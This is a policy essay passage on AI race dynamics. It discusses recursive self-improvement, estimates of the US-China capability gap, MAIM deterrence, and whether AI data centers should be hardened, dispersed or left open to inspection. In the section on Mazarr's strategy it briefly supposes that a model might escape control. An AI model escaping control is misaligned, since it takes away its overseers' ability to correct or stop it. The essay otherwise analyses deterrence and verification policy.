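A short *C* is more plausible if AI is already speeding up AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between two ideas that people often confuse, feedback loops and self-sustaining acceleration. Most technologies have a feedback loop, meaning that their output helps to improve them. Self-sustaining acceleration is much rarer and requires AI systems to speed up progress on their own, with no growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs.

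Automating all the research would not guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Suppose AI does all the research, each generation doubles the speed of research, and the first takes 12 months to build. If each generation needs one and a half times as much work as the one before, the next two take 9 months and then just under 7. If each needs three times as much, they take 18 months and then 27.

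AI companies publish figures on how much of their code or research their own models produce, but they choose what to count and have products to sell. The figures also measure how much of the work AI does, which is a poor guide to how fast the work gets done. If coding takes up 40 percent of a project and AI makes the coding five times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.5 times as fast.

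Independent evidence shows fast but steady progress. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capabilities index and finds that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Models without the newer "reasoning" methods improved by 6 points a year. If research were strongly accelerating itself, we might expect the line to bend upward. The index is a weak test of this, since a point on it has no fixed military or scientific meaning, and a laboratory could be moving faster with models it hasn't released.

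Independent estimates of *G* mostly fall between 4 and 10 months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

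The choice of test explains some of the spread. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with published questions and 8 to 10 months on tests with secret ones. He suspects that Chinese laboratories train toward the published tests, possibly without meaning to. An American government study in May 2026 found a gap similar to his longer one. Chinese developers are more optimistic. When Elon Musk predicted in June that China would match the current frontier by early 2027, a co-founder of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu answered that it "won't take that long".

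Stanford's 2026 AI Index went further and called the performance gap "effectively closed", according to Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*. The Index compared scores, and the top American model led by 2.7 percent in March. A small difference in scores can still take months to close, so this contradicts the other estimates less than it seems to.

Cyber skills may matter most for quickly turning an AI lead into a security advantage, because software needs no factory. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the best open-weight model, the Chinese GLM-5.3, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. That is close to the gap in general capabilities, so there is no sign that China is unusually far behind in cyber.

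The gap can also change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 fell from third in the world in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). That month, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation, or training a model on the answers of a better one. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that a crackdown on distillation, together with export controls, could leave Chinese models up to 9 months behind. If Chinese progress depends partly on access to American models, *G* would grow once an American laboratory kept its best system to itself, as a laboratory close to a decisive capability probably would.

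With Epoch's average gap of 7 months, a strike that set China back 4 months would endanger it only if *C* were between 7 and 11 months, while a 25-month setback would endanger it if *C* were anywhere between 7 and 32 months.

None of this evidence measures *C*. The tests compare what released models can do, and the index tracks how fast their scores rise. Neither involves a submarine, a missile or a working command system. A navy could learn more by measuring how long it takes to get a promising detection method from the laboratory into sensors at sea, but it would have good reason to keep the result secret, so its rivals would still have to guess.

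## Whether AI facilities should be protected or left exposed

Cold War planners made vulnerable weapons less dangerous by putting them in submarines or concrete silos. This calmed both sides because a safer retaliatory force takes nothing away from a rival that does not intend to attack. A bunker for AI research protects its owner from an unprovoked attack, but it also protects whatever the owner does with the research, including a bid for decisive strategic advantage. The rival loses its chance to stop that bid, and it can roughly predict when this will happen by watching the construction.

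Missile defense is a closer Cold War parallel to protecting AI facilities than submarines are. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to leave nearly all their territory undefended, because a country that could block retaliation might risk striking first. Supporters of MAIM make a similar argument about data centers.

### How protection can provoke an attack

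Suppose a government sees an even chance that a rival's project will produce a decisive system. The government would lose 100 units if that happened and nothing otherwise, and it will know in a year which outcome to expect. It would lose 40 units by attacking, but the attack would prevent 90 percent of the loss from the rival's system.

If the site stays exposed, the government can wait a year and attack only if the news is bad. The news is bad half the time, and the government then loses 50, with 40 from the attack itself and 10 from losses the attack fails to prevent. Otherwise it loses nothing, so waiting loses it 25 on average. It would lose 45 on average by attacking at once, so it waits.

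Suppose the owner now starts building a shield that will be ready within the year and will cut the effect of an attack to 20 percent. Once the shield is ready, an attack would cause a loss of 40 to prevent a loss of 20, so the government would never make it. Waiting now leads to an average loss of 50, while attacking at once still leads to a loss of 45. The government should therefore attack before the shield is finished, even though it thinks the project is no more dangerous than before.

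In this example, an unfinished shield provokes an attack only if the government puts the chance of a decisive system above 44 percent. An owner who builds early, when few people take the danger seriously, provokes nobody. If an attack meant a war with a loss of 90, the government should hold back whatever the odds. Protection is therefore most likely to provoke deniable sabotage that would do the attacker little harm, late in a race. Many players in RAND's Cyber Surprise game were drawn to such sabotage when China's software repairs began to shut American spies out.

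### The case for exposure

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. If each state can still stop the other's project next year, neither has to act now. MAIM also includes measures to keep this balance stable, such as placing data centers far from cities, opening them to inspection and agreeing on steps of escalation.

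Putting a data center in a remote place limits the number of people an attack would kill, but it also makes attacking less risky for the attacker. In his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, Mueller mentions that a state could do the opposite and place likely targets near civilians, so that escalation looks more likely if an enemy hits them. Suppose the attacker would lose 90 in a war, and the victim would go to war 60 percent of the time over a site in a city but only 20 percent of the time over one in the desert. The attacker's expected loss is then 54 for the city site and 18 for the desert site, so a rival that would avoid a loss of 40 by attacking should attack only the desert site. Remote siting partly helps MAIM, since a threat that nobody dares to carry out deters very little, but it makes people safer only if the attacks it invites stay small.

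Hendrycks and Khoja suggest checking where chips are located and using AI to help inspect data centers. In principle, an AI inspector could search a laboratory's records and report only whether the laboratory had broken a rule, so no foreign official would see its methods. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, are pessimistic about traditional arms control for AI, because civilian and military uses are so intertwined that checking compliance would mean intruding on both military and economic secrets. Inspectors would also learn exactly where to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this because they want rival projects to stay both visible and vulnerable. They doubt that states will rush to build a verification system without a strong reason, and think the threat of sabotage could provide one.

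The steps of escalation are meant to give a rival time to stop or negotiate. A state would start with mild interference and make clear what would come next. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a state can use early sabotage to tell a rival it has crossed a line, if all other communication has failed. Such a warning is hard to give secretly, because a laboratory that blames a ruined training run on its own software won't know it was warned. But a state that claims responsibility gives the victim someone to retaliate against.

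Exposure also leaves the owner with a reason to rush and skip safety tests. Mueller notes that the American AI industry is large, partly redundant and mostly private, so deliberately making it vulnerable enough to reassure China would be difficult both physically and politically. A site left vulnerable to China would probably be vulnerable to Russian hackers as well.

Hendrycks and Khoja defend exposure only as a temporary condition. They hope MAIM can hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until states can move to a deterrence regime they can verify.

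### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry more resilient, which would protect its research, and preparing the United States to quickly counter new AI-enabled weapons if an adversary gets ahead. This strategy would neither win the race to AGI nor slow it down.

According to *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an unsigned blog review of the strategy, the measures include hardened infrastructure, duplicate systems, dispersal and protection for personnel. Two new bodies, a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI, would help the government spot dangerous military uses of AI and respond to them faster. The review also says Frelinger and Mueller reject large-scale preventive attacks on AI infrastructure, which could set off a catastrophic escalation.

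The term "rideout" comes from the nuclear practice of riding out an attack. Unlike surviving missiles, which can be used to retaliate, data centers that survive an attack mostly resume work, so rideout has to deter attackers by making an attack look futile.

Mueller explains in a chapter of Kreps and colleagues why protecting facilities is hard. The owner pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can pick any weak point that remains. A cheap attack may be worth trying even if it will almost certainly fail. If success would save the attacker 60, a hacking attempt costing 1 makes sense at any chance of success above about 1.7 percent, whereas a war costing 50 needs a chance above 83 percent. Hardening will discourage bombers far more than hackers, although it can still limit the damage hackers do.

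The argument for leaving AI facilities exposed despite the risks is that a sprint to AGI relies on many things going right. According to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, the United States has to get there first, the benefits have to come quickly, they have to last, rivals have to refrain from preventive attack, and society has to cope with the disruption. If these five assumptions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance of all five being true would be about one in three.

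The same review finds a contradiction in the plan for an intelligence center. It says Frelinger and Mueller criticize MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, but rely on the new center to notice dangerous applications early enough to counter them. This objection is only partly right. Intelligence agencies know how to watch the ships, factories and sea trials needed for a network of submarine-hunting sensors, but a cyberweapon may give no such warning.

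The review's more serious objection is that self-improving AI could move too fast for anyone to ride out. If a rival's conversion time is 9 months, a countermeasure that takes 12 months will arrive too late. But resilience can still help by shortening the delay an attack causes. In the earlier example, a state that trailed by 6 months could not catch up in time after a 12-month delay. If backups cut the delay to 2 months, it catches up after 8 months, just in time. The leading power therefore has some reason to welcome its rival's backups, since they make the rival less desperate. Schelling similarly suggested that the richer side might pay for the other's warning equipment.

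### Mazarr's resilience without threats

Mazarr shares the emphasis on resilience but disputes MAIM's account of the danger. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields and by several technical routes. If so, there will be no single moment when one country can seize control of the others, and no obvious moment to attack.

His strategy, "Resilient Equilibrium", has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. Each would learn as much as it could about the other's programs, and the United States would keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind. The fourth and largest part is resilience across society, including concealed and dispersed computing, disaster recovery, and training for the public.

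Mazarr wants such a broad program because he expects many future threats to have little to do with rival governments. A small group might use AI to design a pathogen, or a model might escape control. Bombing Chinese data centers would prevent neither, while better public health and cybersecurity would be useful even if no state ever attacked. To deter states, he would preserve the ability to retaliate in many different ways, which is the part of Cold War deterrence that MAIM leaves out.

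Two parts of Mazarr's proposal conflict. If both governments hide their AI facilities and try to find out everything about each other's, either the concealment or the intelligence gathering has to fail. Mazarr also concedes that leaders might turn to violence if a single, profound threshold did appear. He says most reports show that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model. That expectation supports reassurance now, but it could change faster than either country could build what he recommends.

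A country that believes it can recover from losing the AI race has less reason to attack. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that frequent AI accidents could let countries that manage them well overtake those that reached advanced AI first. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year, but accidents reduce that by 40 for the leader and 10 for the follower. A follower that starts two years late catches up in total net benefits six years after the leader began. This could ease the fear of a lasting economic defeat, but it would not reassure a government that expects its rival to disarm it within a year.

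### Comparing the measures

The three positions overlap more when we look at particular measures. A measure that weakens the preemptive motive can leave a rival's preventive motive unchanged or even strengthen it.

| Measure | Preemptive motive | Rival's preventive motive | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup copies of weights | Weaker | Little change | Harder to prove that a model is gone |
| Spare transformers | Weaker | Little change | No harder |
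| Spare chips | Weaker | Stronger if the owner can install them quickly | Harder unless inspectors can seal them |
| Dispersal | Weaker once complete | Stronger while under way | Harder |
| Underground sites | Weaker once complete | Much stronger during construction | Much harder |
| Military command off commercial servers | Weaker | Little change | Easier |
| Promises not to attack | Weaker if believed | Little change | No harder |

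A backup of a model's weights gives a rival little to object to, since it adds no computing power. A spare electrical transformer is even less threatening, because it can't be used to train models while it is in storage, and it could save a damaged site a long wait for a replacement.

Spare chips are more ambiguous. A state with 100,000 chips running and 30,000 in storage can replace some of what it loses in an attack, but if it has enough electricity, it can also plug in the spares at any time and expand its program by 30 percent. Chips also lose value as better ones appear, so a company in a race will be tempted to use its reserve. Foreign inspectors could count the stored chips and seal the building, much as nuclear inspectors seal containers of uranium.

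Dispersing AI facilities across many sites forces an attacker to plan a larger campaign, which is more likely to start a full war and therefore harder to justify. It also makes inspection harder. A team that can make 20 visits a year could inspect each of 10 sites twice a year, but each of 200 sites only once a decade.

An underground site has the longest dangerous period because it takes the longest to build. If an ordinary data center takes two years to build and an underground one takes four times as long, a rival has eight years to decide whether to attack before the underground site is finished. Once finished, the site would still have cooling equipment and power lines on the surface that a rival could target.

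**Separating military command.** If a data center helps direct an army, the enemy has a reason to hit it on the first day of a war. Iranian state media and Russia's defense ministry both cited military use after strikes on data centers. If armed forces keep their command systems elsewhere, an attack on commercial sites weakens them less, and the forces lose less by waiting. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, recommends investing in redundant communications and secure control systems even with today's technology.

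Separating military work from civilian data centers also makes inspection easier, because a government can more readily admit foreign inspectors to a building that holds no war plans. But the armed forces then have to buy their own chips, and an enemy may not believe they have left the civilian sites. Separation also doesn't reduce a rival's fear of the research itself.

A promise not to attack works by lowering the other state's estimate of the chance that it will be attacked. If that state would strike only when it put the chance above 83 percent, as in one of the earlier examples, a promise that lowers its estimate from 85 to 60 percent prevents a war. But a state that expects to lose more by falling behind than by fighting has a reason to strike even if it believes the promise.

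India and Pakistan signed an agreement in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. They have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992, including during several crises, even though the lists contain the information an attacker would want. An AI agreement would be harder to police, because a sabotaged training run may be less obvious than a bombed reactor. Better ways of identifying saboteurs would make such an agreement more valuable without threatening anyone who kept it, and Mueller considers them clearly desirable.

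### Telling protection from preparation for a breakout

In September 2009, Iran disclosed that it was building the Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom. It told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had chosen the site because of threats of military attack. The American government said the plant was the wrong size for a peaceful program. With room for about 3,000 centrifuges, it was too small to fuel a power station but could have enriched enough uranium for about one bomb a year. Both accounts could be true, because a country planning to build a weapon also has reason to fear an attack.

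*Analytical Evaluation Report* raises the same problem about Rideout, warning that Beijing could take American hardening for "breakout preparation" or a sign of offensive intent. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inference in some circumstances. They think a state that hardened its project and refused transparency and negotiation, despite growing pressure, would give others ample evidence of its hostile intentions.

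A state's decision to harden its AI facilities is weak evidence that it is planning a bid for dominance, because a state that fears sabotage has an innocent reason to do the same. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a rival has such a plan, and that 90 percent of states with such plans would harden, as would 60 percent of states that are merely afraid. Seeing the rival harden then raises the chance only to 27 percent. Each act of sabotage makes frightened states more likely to harden, which makes hardening weaker evidence. Refusing to admit inspectors is better evidence, though a frightened state might refuse them too.

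Mueller argues in Kreps and colleagues that most measures to protect AI give their owner little offensive power, and that many threaten no one. He grants that a state can't maximize both the protection that deters attack and the vulnerability that reassures rivals. He also advises a leading power not to oversell what AGI could do for its armed forces, since rivals will react to what they believe. His first point is convincing for electrical transformers and backups, but less so for a shield around the most advanced training site, because China would fear the model inside more than the shield itself.

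Mazarr would answer that progress is gradual and uneven, so there is no sudden breakout for hardened data centers to protect. If both governments believe this, they can harden their data centers without causing much alarm. If one of them stops believing it, the argument fails when it is most needed, and the governments must rely on the promises and transparency in his strategy to limit alarm.

Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make intentions easier to read by enforcing visible differences between military and civilian AI, such as separate hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies would have a commercial reason to join if members could sell to governments and outsiders lost access to valuable markets. But a breakout could begin with general research in a civilian laboratory, and accurate civilian labels would not reveal it.

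The 1972 arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union let each side count the other's missile submarines without making them vulnerable. Neither side had to reveal where its submarines were patrolling, but both promised not to use deliberate concealment to prevent the other from verifying compliance. Satellites could count submarines in the shipyards, and the submarines were hard to find once they were at sea. Governments could similarly count AI chips as they left the factory and let owners keep the location of their backup weights secret. This would make a large hidden program much harder to build, but it would not reveal what the declared chips were used for.
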